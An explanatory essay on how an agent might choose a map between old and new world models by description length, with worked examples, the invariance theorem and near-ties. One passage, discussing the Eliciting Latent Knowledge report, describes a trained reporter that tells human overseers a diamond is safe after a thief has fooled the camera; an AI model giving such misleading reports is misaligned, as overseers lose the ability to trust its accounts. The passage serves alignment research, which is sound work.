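# Choosing maps between world models by description length: dependence on the reference machine, and near-ties

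## Choosing a map between world models by its description length

A world model, also called an ontology, is a set of possible states together with rules for how the states change and what an agent observes in them. An agent's goal is often a utility function, which gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. When the agent replaces its world model with a more accurate one, the old utility function no longer applies, because the new model has different states. To keep its goal, the agent needs a map, which is a function from the new model's states to the old model's states. It can then give each new state the utility of the corresponding old state.

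Many maps between two world models are usually possible, and agents that use different maps can pursue different things. One proposal is to choose the map with the shortest description, much as scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. But switching from one programming language to another can change description lengths by up to some constant number of bits. Two rival maps may differ by fewer bits than that, so the choice of language can determine which map is chosen.

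Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the need for a map through the example of an agent whose task is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and carbon is a basic kind of object in the agent's model. Then experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics. If the agent can only consider worlds made of basic atoms, the simplest one that fits the new results probably contains an enormous computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The agent would then try to make diamond in the world outside that computer. The programmers would have wanted the agent to use a map from the new model to the old one that treats a nucleus with six protons as carbon, and to go on as before.

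Even this map has a close rival. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons, while the common form of carbon has six of each. The old model contained no neutrons, so it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. "Six protons" is a shorter condition than "six protons and six neutrons", so a rule that picks the shortest map would probably count it. Arbital treats this as a question of values, like how much to care about chimpanzees after learning that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

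### Maps between finite models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, worked with models small enough to write out in full. A finite state model has a finite set of states that the agent does not see directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, whose probabilities depend only on that next state. A model with n states therefore consists of one n × n table of transition probabilities, Tˣ, for each action x, and one table of observation probabilities, A. The available actions and observations belong to the agent's body, so they stay the same when the model changes.

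Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀. Given a map φ from O₁ to O₀, the composition U∘φ (apply φ first, then U) assigns a number to each state of O₁. This is the translated utility. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so that it can send a new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the translated utility of that state is then an average. He wanted φ to meet three conditions:

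1. The structure of the two models should determine φ, and the labels of the states should make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, that is, identical except for the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism: a one-to-one matching of states that preserves every transition and observation probability.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

The third condition matters most in practice. An agent has no reason to adopt a new model that is identical to its old one, but two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

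To turn these conditions into a procedure, de Blanc looked for φ together with a second function φ⁻¹ that runs from old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, apply the old model's transition for some action, and translate back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations. He measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), a standard measure of how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P, which is zero when they are equal. The quantity to minimise is

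Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper's formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the matrix dimensions inconsistent. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.) Every term in the criterion measures misfit, and none measures how complicated φ is.

De Blanc's one test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values, found several local optima, and kept the best. In that solution, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, the new second cell maps to the old second cell, and the new fourth cell maps to the old third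 cell. The new middle cell maps to the two old middle cells with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would want.

This result is encouraging, but the case is easy because the agent can see the ends of the corridor and the goal is at one of them. If the goal had been the second cell of the old corridor, the same φ would have given utility 1 to the second cell of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third. It is not obvious whether this is right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

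### Description length and two-part codes

A simplicity term needs a measure of simplicity, and the most general one comes from algorithmic information theory. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain that any program that prints a string and then halts counts as a description of that string. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short description, since a program can simply print a one 10,000 times in a loop. A typical string of coin tosses has no description much shorter than the string itself.

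Defining description length requires a fixed reference machine, which is a universal programming language that can express any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on this machine. Here U denotes the machine only as a subscript, because the letter is also the usual name for a utility function. Changing the reference machine changes K_U(x) by at most an additive constant that does not depend on x.

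A map between finite models is easy to describe in this way, because it is a finite table. If the old model has n₀ states and the new one has n₁, a table that lists an old state for every new state takes about n₁ log₂ n₀ bits. For a deterministic map from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell one, that is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. For larger models, a program can be much shorter than the table. Suppose the old corridor has 2¹⁹ cells (about half a million) and the agent discovers that each of them is really two. A full table takes 2²⁰ × 19 bits, or about 20 million. A program that halves the cell number and drops the remainder computes the same map in perhaps a few hundred bits.

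Maps with short descriptions are rare. There are fewer than 2ᵐ descriptions with fewer than m bits, so most strings, and hence most tables, have no description much shorter than themselves. By the counting argument that Grünwald and Vitányi give, fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table. This rarity is part of the appeal of choosing by length. However, no program can compute K_U(x) for every x. One can find shorter and shorter descriptions of a map, but there is no general way to confirm that the latest one is the shortest. In practice, anyone who applies the rule will therefore compare upper bounds, or lengths in some simpler fixed code.

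The agent already has both world models when it looks for a map, so the map's description length should not include the length of describing them. We can exclude it by using the conditional complexity K_U(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, an essay on communication between agents, uses this conditional form. For maps, the relevant quantity is K_U(φ | O₀, O₁). It does not automatically meet the condition that labels must not matter, because a program receives the two models as written lists of states and refers to a state by its name or its place in the list. Renaming the states can therefore change a map's description length.

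The information distance between two strings x and y is max{K_U(x|y), K_U(y|x)}, the larger of the two conditional complexities. Up to a logarithmic term, it equals the length of the shortest program that turns x into y and y into x. It therefore measures how far apart two world models are, but does not determine which map to use between them.

The shortest map of all is usually a useless one, such as the map that sends every new state to the same old state. Simplicity has to compete with fit, and a two-part code puts both into the same unit. It is a description that first states the map and then states the data with the map's help. Its length is

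L(φ) + L(data | φ).

Here L(φ) is the number of bits needed to state the map. The data are the agent's record of actions and observations, and L(data | φ) is the number of bits needed to write down the observations for someone who knows the actions, the map and both models. If the old model, read through the map, gives the observations probability p, then L(data | φ) is about −log₂ p. A map that sends states to the wrong places leads to poor predictions, so the observations take more bits to record. The general idea is well established in statistics. Grünwald and Vitányi describe splitting a string into a structural part and a random part, and relate this to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, a practical method for choosing statistical models. Applying the general idea to maps between world models is an extra step.

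De Blanc's corridor criterion is roughly the second part of the two-part code, L(data | φ), without the first part. He minimised a sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences. Measured in bits, each divergence is the expected number of extra bits per symbol when someone encodes data from one distribution with the best code for another. The match is only rough because his sum runs in both directions and counts every state once, however often the agent visits it.

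Adding the first part, the length of the map itself, would change how one judges his solution. His φ is a table with four rows and five columns. Each column has three free probabilities, and stating each to three decimal places takes about ten bits, so a plain listing takes about 150 bits. A deterministic table takes 10. The stochastic map therefore has the better two-part score only if it shortens the description of the data by more than 140 bits, which requires a fairly long record. A code that exploits the fact that most entries are 0 or 1 would need far fewer than 150 bits, so the break-even point depends on the code as well as on the maps.

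Penalizing the map's description length is useful because data constrain the map only in states that the agent has reached. In the diamond example, one map counts every six-proton nucleus as carbon. Another does so except in one distant galaxy, where it counts six-proton nuclei as lead. Both maps fit the agent's observations so far equally well, but the second needs extra bits to specify the galaxy. Without some penalty of this kind, nothing rules out endlessly many maps with odd exceptions.

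### Has anyone proposed the simplest map?

The rule is to choose, among all maps φ from the new world model to the old, the one that minimises L(φ) + L(data | φ), and to translate the utility function with it. No published work appears to state this rule in full. The nearest published proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. For the sake of analysis, they suppose that both the predictor and the human overseers represent the world as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

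"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a reporter that computes each variable in the human's network from variables in the predictor's. This reporter, called the direct translator, is a map in the sense used here. The worry is that training could instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video and works out what a human would conclude from them. If a thief has fooled the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Both reporters can answer every question in the training data perfectly, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The report therefore suggests that "perhaps we can avoid the bad reporter by penalizing 'complexity.'" The human simulator has to contain a whole model of the human's beliefs and an inference procedure. The direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, which seems shorter.

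Christiano and colleagues do not think this works in general, because the translator's length can grow with the size of the predictor while the simulator's does not. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an online essay about the same problem, raises the similar worry that a strict simplicity requirement might rule out the correct translator.

Their proposal differs from the two-part rule in its penalty and in what it compares. In their pseudocode the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, and it does not include program length. They leave the exact measure open, since they expect every version to fail in the same situation. They want to separate a translator from something that does not translate at all, whereas an agent with a new world model may face several genuine translators that disagree. One of their footnotes does come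 very close to a two-part code, though, because it effectively considers the joint description length of the predictor and the reporter. Someone who already knows the human's model learns a lot about the predictor from being told how the two correspond. A translator's parameters could therefore do "double duty" and help to describe the predictor, so the predictor and the direct translator together might take fewer parameters than the predictor and the human simulator.

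The same authors also explain why fit alone is not enough. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that a burgled room looks exactly like a safe one. A map that sends "burgled" to "safe" is the wrong translation, but it reproduces what a human would expect to see and does well on a criterion such as de Blanc's.

Other work on translating between world models doesn't use simplicity to choose the map. *REPL's and ELK*, a short online proposal, uses the same basic set-up as the corridor paper: a map F from machine states to human states, and a machine utility that applies F and then the human utility. It compares predicting the next state with the machine's model and then translating it with translating first and then predicting with the human's model. It chooses F to minimise the distance between the two results plus a multiple of the difference in their utilities. *Modeling Human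 Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that converts the features of one ontology exactly into those of another, but the definition doesn't rank functions that satisfy this condition. Arbital uses simplicity to choose among hypotheses about the world, not among maps. For maps, it says there are no "candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period", which is hard to reconcile with the corridor paper unless it means a formula that would work for rich models as well as tiny ones.

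The simplest-map rule therefore takes the map and the translated utility from de Blanc, the penalty on complexity from Christiano and colleagues, and the measure of length from algorithmic information theory. There are many theorems about this measure, but their implications for maps mostly have to be worked out case by case.

### A ring of eight cells

The consequences are easy to calculate in a small constructed example. The old world model is a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise. The agent can "step clockwise" or "stay", and both actions always succeed. Its sensor gives the same reading in every cell. Neither model singles out a starting cell. The utility is 1 on cell 0 and 0 on the other seven.

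The new world model is an identical ring labelled 0′ to 7′, again in clockwise order. The numbers in the new labels are only for bookkeeping. Nothing in either model connects 0′ with 0 any more than with 5.

A map φ preserves the dynamics if stepping and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping. Suppose that φ sends 0′ to cell k. One step clockwise from 0′ leads to 1′, and one step from k leads to k + 1, so φ has to send 1′ to k + 1. The same argument fixes 2′, 3′ and all the rest. After eight steps both rings are back where they began, so the conditions are consistent. The action "stay" and the constant sensor add no further constraint. For each k from 0 to 7 there is exactly one such map:

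φₖ(i′) = i + k (mod 8).

Of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 functions from the new cells to the old ones, only the eight rotations preserve the dynamics. Reflections do not, because they would turn clockwise steps into anticlockwise ones.

The eight rotations give eight different translated utilities. Under φ₀ the valuable cell is 0′. Under φ₃ it is 5′, since 5 + 3 = 8, which is 0 on the ring. In general, U∘φₖ is 1 on the single cell whose number plus k is a multiple of eight, and 0 elsewhere. An agent using φ₀ should stay at 0′ forever, but if φ₃ was the correct map, it will collect no utility there.

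The criteria that rely on fit cannot choose between these maps. For all eight values of k, every term in de Blanc's sum is zero when φ = φₖ and φ⁻¹ is its true inverse. No other pair of functions makes every term zero. For the action "stay", the sum is zero only if φ⁻¹ exactly undoes φ, which rules out stochastic maps. The action "step clockwise" then rules out everything except the rotations. The two routes in *REPL's and ELK* also agree perfectly under every rotation.

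For the ring, the first two conditions on φ conflict. The eight new cells are structurally indistinguishable, so a rule that ignores labels must treat them all alike. It could map every new cell to a uniform distribution over the eight old ones, but then each new cell would have a translated utility of 1/8, and the agent would have no reason to move or to stay. That map also isn't an isomorphism, which the second condition requires because the models are isomorphic. The corridor doesn't have this problem because its visible ends and two directions of movement break the symmetry.

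The agent receives the same reading wherever it goes, so the L(data | φₖ) term of the two-part score is the same for every k. Only the L(φₖ) term can distinguish the rotations, and its value depends on the code used to write them.

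## What the invariance theorem says about comparing two maps

Changing the reference machine can change the description length of each rotation, but only by a limited amount. This limit comes from the invariance theorem, a basic result of algorithmic information theory. The theorem holds because a universal language can run programs written in any other language by using an interpreter, which is a program that reads them and carries them out.

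Let U and V be two reference machines. According to the theorem, there is a number a that depends on U and V, but not on x, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a for every string x.

To prove the inequality, we use a U-program i that interprets V. Such a program exists because U can express any program, and it satisfies U(iq) = V(q) for every V-program q. If q is the shortest V-program for x, it has K_V(x) bits, so iq is a U-program for x whose length is K_V(x) plus the length of i. The shortest U-program for x can't be longer than iq, so the inequality holds with a equal to the length of i.

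U must be able to detect where the interpreter ends and the V-program starts. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) makes this possible by numbering all the machines and beginning each program with the number of the machine to imitate. The number is written in a code whose end U can detect. This takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits for machine number n.

Bédard also proves the theorem for conditional complexity, which is the version that matters for maps. The interpreter passes the extra input y along, so that U(iq, y) = V(q, y), and the rest of the proof is the same. The constant a doesn't depend on the two world models, however large they are.

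### From one length to a difference between two

The theorem concerns a single length, and choosing a map means comparing two. No published work appears to take this step for maps, but it needs only subtraction. Suppose that running V's programs on U costs a bits and running U's programs on V costs b bits. Leaving the world models out of the notation, every map φ then satisfies

−b ≤ K_U(φ) − K_V(φ) ≤ a.

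The same holds for a rival map ψ. Let G_U = K_U(ψ) − K_U(φ) be the gap between them on U, and let G_V be the gap on V. Subtracting one set of inequalities from the other gives

|G_U − G_V| ≤ a + b.

In the worst case, moving from V to U lengthens the shorter map's description by a bits and shortens the other's by b, so the same map is sure to remain shorter only if the gap on V is more than a + b bits. If a is 100 and b is 150, a gap of 300 bits on V is still at least 50 bits on U, but a gap of 200 bits could become a 50-bit gap in favor of the other map.

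Adding the data term doesn't change this bound if L(data | φ) is −log₂ p, because that number is the same on every machine. If L(data | φ) is instead the length of a separate program, each total contains two lengths that depend on the machine, and the bound doubles to 2(a + b).

The actual change is often much smaller, because the interpreter usually adds length to both maps. If the shortest U-programs for φ and ψ both consist of the V-interpreter followed by a V-program, both lengths increase by a and the gap between them doesn't change. The ranking can reverse only if one of the machines has a feature that shortens one map and not the other.

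### One bit for any map

A machine with such a feature is easy to build. For any map φ, we can define a machine W that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, W outputs φ and stops. If the bit is 0, W runs the rest of the program on U. W is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front. On W, φ has length 1 and every other map ψ has length K_U(ψ) + 1, so φ has the shortest description of any map.

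This is consistent with the invariance theorem because the interpreter overheads, a and b, are large enough to allow it. Running U's programs on W adds 1 bit. In the other direction, the worst case is φ itself, whose shortest program grows from 1 bit on W to K_U(φ) bits on U, an increase of K_U(φ) − 1. So a + b is exactly K_U(φ). The gap between φ and a rival ψ is K_U(ψ) − K_U(φ) on U and K_U(ψ) on W, so it also changes by exactly K_U(φ). Therefore, no bound smaller than a + b can hold for all pairs of machines.

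The ring of eight cells has eight such machines, one for each rotation. All of them are universal, and an agent that used the shortest map would go to a different cell for each machine.

People who compete to write very short programs know the same trick. In *Combinator Golf*, Lynn looks for the smallest self-interpreter, a program that runs programs of its own language. The languages are built from a few basic functions called combinators. If one combinator is itself an interpreter and has the code "1", the language has a 1-bit self-interpreter. Lynn considers this too easy and admits only combinators whose definitions have at most three arguments and three function applications. The same freedom to design the language lets someone build a universal machine that misleads an agent, and it has prompted several attempts to single out one machine as the natural choice.

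### A reversal in two existing languages

Like contrived machines, languages that people designed for other purposes can reverse a comparison, at least when the maps are simple.

Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse, and its old world model contains a single number, the temperature. The agent's goal is to keep that number at 20 degrees. The new model has two coordinates, the air temperature and the soil temperature. One map sends the old temperature to the first coordinate, and the other sends it to the second. Suppose the air and soil have so far had the same temperature, so the agent's records fit both maps equally well.

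*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives binary codes for two very small languages. In one of them, the lambda calculus, every program is a function. The symbol λ introduces an argument, and a number in the body refers to an argument, counting outward from the nearest λ. So λλ2 is the function that takes two arguments and returns the first, and λλ1 returns the second. The code for λ is 00, the code for applying one term to another starts with 01, and argument number i is written as i ones followed by a zero. λλ2 is therefore coded as 00 00 110, which has 7 bits, and λλ1 as 00 00 10, which has 6.

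No shorter terms do the same job. Tromp lists the five smallest closed terms (those with no free variables), which take 4, 6, 7, 8 and 8 bits. The 4-bit term is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the next two are λλ1 and λλ2.

Combinatory logic has no variables. It has two basic functions, K and S, with the rules K x y = x and S x y z = x z (y z). Their codes are 01 and 00, and a 1 in front of two terms means that the first applies to the second. K already returns the first of two arguments, so the first-coordinate map takes 2 bits. For the second coordinate, SK works:

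S K x y = K y (x y) = y.

Its code, 1 00 01, has 5 bits. A term with n basic functions has 3n − 1 bits, so the only shorter terms are K and S, and neither returns its second argument. Some descriptions of the language swap the codes for K and S, but this doesn't affect the lengths.

In binary lambda calculus, the second-coordinate map is shorter by 1 bit, so the agent should regulate the soil. In binary combinatory logic, the first-coordinate map is shorter by 3 bits, so the agent should regulate the air. These results come from the encodings, not from anything about greenhouses. The lambda code uses longer numbers for earlier arguments, and combinatory logic has K as a basic function. If the new model listed soil before air, both results would switch.

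Adding a third coordinate, such as the temperature of the leaves, gives a less regular pattern. The table shows the shortest terms in both languages.

| Map | Binary lambda calculus | Binary combinatory logic |
|---|---|---|
| First of two | λλ2, 7 bits | K, 2 bits |
| Second of two | λλ1, 6 bits | SK, 5 bits |
| First of three | λλλ3, 10 bits | S(KK)K, 11 bits |
| Second of three | λλλ2, 9 bits | KK, 5 bits |
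| Third of three | λλλ1, 8 bits | K(SK), 8 bits |

With three coordinates, the map with the shortest description selects the last coordinate in the lambda calculus and the middle one in combinatory logic. It would be hard to argue that either map is simpler in some deeper sense.

These figures are the lengths of terms, and a program for a universal machine can have a slightly different length. Tromp turns each language into a universal machine that reads a term and applies it to the rest of the input, which ends in a marker called nil. A program can then contain raw data as well as instructions. Working out the two-coordinate example on these machines gives 9 bits for the first coordinate and 4 for the second in the lambda calculus, against 5 and 8 in combinatory logic. The reversal is still there, and it is larger. The figure of 4 bits is partly an accident. Nil is the same term as λλ1,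 so the identity function outputs the second-coordinate map when it has nothing else to read.

Tromp also reports an example, unrelated to maps, in which changing the language reverses which of two programs is shorter. Recursive programs in these languages need a fixpoint operator, which lets a function call itself. Haskell Curry's version takes 25 bits in binary lambda calculus, and Alan Turing's takes 30. After translation into combinatory logic, Curry's takes 65 bits and Turing's takes 59. A third version takes only 35 bits in combinatory logic, and an exhaustive computer search found nothing shorter.

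### How large interpreters are

To apply the a + b bound to real languages, one needs the sizes of actual interpreters. People have published several very small ones.

| Interpreter for | Written in | Bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 210 | Tromp |
| A language with six combinators | Itself | 236 | Lynn |
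| Binary combinatory logic | Itself | 263 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary combinatory logic | 617 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Itself | 1,269 | Mazonka and Cristofani, cited by Tromp |
| Turing machines | Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 | Penrose, cited by Tromp |

For the universal machines based on the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, Tromp proves that

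K_λ(x) ≤ K_CL(x) + 130.

The 130 bits are the 124-bit interpreter plus 6 bits that turn it into a universal machine. He describes this as the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. For the other direction, he states without proof a bound of 617 bits, which applies to a redesigned version of the lambda machine. The two bounds give a + b = 747. The greenhouse maps differ by 5 bits on one machine and 3 bits on the other, both far less than 747, so the theorem does not rule out a reversal.

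Published sizes are upper bounds on the length of the shortest interpreter, since someone may find a shorter program. The 263-bit interpreter in the table took 536 bits under the most basic method of translating from the lambda calculus, before better translation methods and a better fixpoint operator shortened it. Tromp conjectured that his 210-bit self-interpreter was the smallest possible for any binary version of the lambda calculus. But his later web page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a universal machine of 232 bits, where the original had 236. Both machines end in the same 24-bit term, so the 4-bit reduction is in the interpreter, which is now 206 bits.

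The maximum change in a gap from switching between these two machines could therefore be well below 747 bits. It is at least 8 bits, because the greenhouse gap moves from 5 bits in favour of one map to 3 bits in favour of the other.

Larger languages generally need larger interpreters. The same web page has an 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter, written in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads whole bytes. It doesn't include the reverse interpreter, so only one of the two constants for this pair of languages has a published value. An interpreter for a full-sized language such as Python would be far longer. Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the field, wanted a complexity measure whose constants, relative to other natural measures, were at most a few hundred bits. The constants for the small languages here are close to that, but a few hundred bits is still a lot when the objects being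 described are maps.

### Why long strings are different

Bédard remarks that the constant between two languages such as Lisp and Python may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. If the shortest program for a one-megabyte file is nearly as long as the file itself, which is 8 million bits, a change of 747 bits is about 0.01 percent of that program's length. The rate at which a string's complexity grows with its length is the same on every machine, and much of algorithmic information theory consists of results of this kind.

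The theorem gives one constant that works for all strings, but this constrains any single string very little because the constant can be larger than the string's whole description, as it is for a machine that has the string built in. The constant is also larger than the whole description for maps between small world models. On Tromp's lambda machine, a 4-bit program copies the rest of its input to the output, so no string needs more than its own length plus 4 bits. The 10-bit tables for the five-cell corridor therefore have descriptions of at most 14 bits, and no two of these descriptions can differ in length by anything near 747 bits. A gap that large requires a table of roughly 750 bits, such as one that maps 250 new states to eight old ones.

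Larger models help in some comparisons. In the corridor with about a million new cells, the map that halves the cell number is about 20 million bits shorter than a typical table, so it remains shorter in any language whose interpreter has a remotely practical length. But a random table is not a serious candidate. A more plausible rival adds one to the cell number before halving it, which pairs each cell with its other neighbour. Its program is also short, and its length differs from the first program's by only a few bits. Good maps tend to be short however large the models are, so the differences in length between them are often small.

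A gap that grows with the size of the models will eventually exceed any constant, but the models may have to be extremely large. In a ring with n labelled cells, the rotation that moves nothing has a program of constant length, while most rotations need about log₂ n bits to state how far they turn. For this gap to exceed 747 bits, the ring would need more than 2⁷⁴⁷ cells, a number with 225 digits.

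### Logarithmic error terms

Many theorems in this field hold only up to a logarithmic term, which is harmless for long strings and can be serious for close comparisons. The chain rule is a good example. It relates the complexity of a pair to the complexities of its parts. For plain complexity C, in which the machine can see where its program ends, Bédard proves that

C(x, y) = C(x) + C(y | x) + O(log C(x, y)).

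One direction of the proof shows where the logarithm comes from. One can describe the pair by joining the shortest program for x to a program that computes y from x. The description must also mark where the first program ends, which it can do by including that program's length. Encoding the length so that the machine can recognise it takes about 2 log₂ C(x) bits, or about 40 bits if C(x) is a million.

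One could find the length of a map indirectly by taking the complexity of both world models together with the map and subtracting the complexity of the models alone. The error then depends on the size of the models. With million-bit models, an error of around 40 bits is about four times the length of a 10-bit map. Comparing two maps this way cancels the complexity of the models, but the theorem does not guarantee that the two errors cancel.

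The logarithmic term in the information distance causes a similar problem. Suppose the distances from the old model to two possible replacements differ by 20 bits. The lengths of the programs that convert between the old model and each replacement could still rank the two in the opposite order, even on the same reference machine.

Prefix complexity, which requires every program to mark its own end, reduces the error in the chain rule to a constant:

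K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1).

Here x* is the shortest program for x, and it replaces x as the extra input. The drawback is that an agent that has its world models in full may still lack x*. Bédard shows that x* carries the same information as x together with K(x), and no general procedure computes K(x). The constant is also not small. For the half of the equation that puts an upper limit on K(x, y), Tromp obtained 2,288 bits in 2006, and his later page gives 657.

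Switching between plain and prefix complexity can change lengths by a logarithmic amount, so a fair comparison of two maps has to use the same kind for both. Comparing K_U(φ | O₀, O₁) directly with K_U(ψ | O₀, O₁) on a single machine involves none of these error terms.

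## Near-ties that data can break and near-ties that it cannot

Even on a single machine, the comparison between two maps changes as the agent collects observations. Let D be the agent's record so far, and let p_φ(D) be the probability that the old model, read through the map φ, gives to the observations in it. The two-part length of φ is K_U(φ) − log₂ p_φ(D). Subtracting this from the two-part length of a rival map ψ gives the gap between them:

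G_U(D) = [K_U(ψ) − K_U(φ)] + log₂ [p_φ(D) / p_ψ(D)].

A positive gap favors φ. Changing the machine can change the term in the first brackets but not the logarithm, while new data can change only the logarithm. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, where a head start of h bits corresponds to prior odds of 2ʰ to 1.

Suppose we have a list of machines we consider reasonable, and let c be the largest change in the gap that switching between two of them can cause. Two maps are in a near-tie if the gap between them is at most c bits in either direction. For a list of two machines, c is at most a + b, the sum of the lengths of the two interpreters. For Tromp's two machines, c is between 8 and 747 bits. If the list included every universal machine, c would have no upper limit and every pair of maps would be in a near-tie, so the definition is only useful with a restricted list.

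More data can usually break a near-tie if the maps make different predictions, because the logarithm then tends to grow with the number of observations and eventually exceeds any fixed c. The greenhouse maps, for example, tie only while the air and the soil have the same temperature, so a cold night could break the tie. But if the maps are prediction-equivalent, they give every possible series of observations the same probability, whatever the agent does. The logarithm is then always log₂ 1 = 0, so the gap never changes and the choice between the maps depends only on the reference machine.

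### A landmark on the ring

The ring of eight cells has a constant sensor, so data can never break the tie between φ₀ and φ₃. After a million steps, the gap between them is still only the difference between two program lengths.

Now suppose the old ring has a landmark in cell 0, and the sensor reports at each step whether the landmark is in the agent's cell. The report is right 90 percent of the time in every cell. In the new ring the landmark is in 0′, so φ₀ is the correct map. The agent knows it starts in 0′ and keeps stepping clockwise.

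The rotation φ₃ puts the landmark in 5′. In the six cells other than 0′ and 5′, both maps predict no landmark, so they give every report the same probability. In 0′, the report "landmark" has probability 0.9 under φ₀ and 0.1 under φ₃. A correct report there moves the gap by log₂ (0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits in favor of φ₀, and a false one moves it back by the same amount. The average loss for φ₃ on each visit is

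0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.54 bits.

It loses another 2.54 bits in 5′, where it predicts a landmark that isn't there. The total loss is 5.07 bits per lap, or about 0.63 bits per step. The other six wrong rotations lose at the same rate.

If the reference machine gives φ₃ a head start of 100 bits, φ₀ catches up after about 158 steps, or just under 20 laps. The exact number depends on how many sensor reports are false. After 25 laps the agent has 50 reports from the two cells that matter, and φ₀ is ahead unless at least ten of them were false, which has about a 1 in 40 chance. A head start of 747 bits would last about 1,180 steps. With a sensor that is right only 60 percent of the time, a 100-bit head start would last about 3,400 steps, and with one that is right half the time, φ₀ would never catch up.

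The agent's knowledge of its starting cell matters here. If it instead gave all eight new cells equal probability and translated this belief into the old model once, at the start, every rotation would give the eight old cells equal probability. All eight maps would then predict the same reports.

A near-tie that data could break can last indefinitely if acting on the leading map keeps the agent away from that data. Suppose the agent acts on φ₃ because of the 100-bit head start. Its utility is 1 on cell 0, so it goes to 5′ and stays there. At every step φ₃ predicts a landmark that the sensor mostly fails to report, and the head start is gone after about 40 steps. If the goal had been cell 2, the agent would have gone to 7′ instead. φ₃ would lose about 2.5 bits as the agent passed 5′. Once the agent was in 7′, both maps would predict "no landmark" forever, so the agent would stay in the wrong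 cell and φ₃ would keep most of its head start.

Data can also fail to decide between two wrong maps. φ₃ and φ₅ both lose 0.63 bits per step to φ₀, so the gap between φ₃ and φ₅ drifts up and down without a trend. This is harmless as long as the map class includes φ₀. Without φ₀, the preferred map could keep switching between φ₃ and φ₅.

The data term can do this because it counts every observation, whereas de Blanc's criterion counts each state only once. With the landmark in both models, his criterion gives each wrong rotation a total misfit of about 10.1 bits, since the observation tables disagree in two cells and the sum compares them in both directions. This is enough to pick out φ₀ if only misfit counts. But if we added the map's description length to this criterion, the misfit would never overcome a head start of 100 bits, however long the agent walked.

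### Symmetries

The rotations tie on the ring without a landmark because rotating the old ring leaves its rules unchanged. A symmetry of a world model is a one-to-one function σ from its states to its states that preserves every transition and observation probability. If σ is a symmetry of the old model, for any map φ, σ∘φ (apply φ first, then σ) is prediction-equivalent to φ.

The old model computes the probability of a series of observations by starting in the translated state φ(s) and adding up the probabilities of all the paths that could produce those observations. Each path's probability is a product of transition and observation probabilities. Applying σ to every state on a path leaves each factor unchanged, and it turns the paths that start at φ(s) into the paths that start at σ(φ(s)), one for one. The sums from the two starting states are therefore equal. This holds for every series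 of actions, so the agent can't tell the maps apart by experimenting.

A symmetry must keep each action the same. Reversing de Blanc's corridor would turn "step left" into "step right", so it isn't a symmetry, even if the sensor gives the same reading at both ends. De Blanc requires φ to be an isomorphism when the two models are isomorphic, but he doesn't say which one. There are exactly as many isomorphisms as the old model has symmetries, so his condition doesn't determine φ when there is more than one.

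The landmark in cell 0 removes every symmetry of the ring except the identity. An identical landmark in cell 4 would restore the half turn. φ₀ and φ₄ would then be tied forever, and an agent that values only cell 0 could not learn whether to go to 0′ or 4′. Such a tie matters only if the symmetry changes the utility of some state. If the agent valued cells 0 and 4 equally, the half turn would change no utilities, so φ₀ and φ₄ would still be tied but would give the same translated utility.

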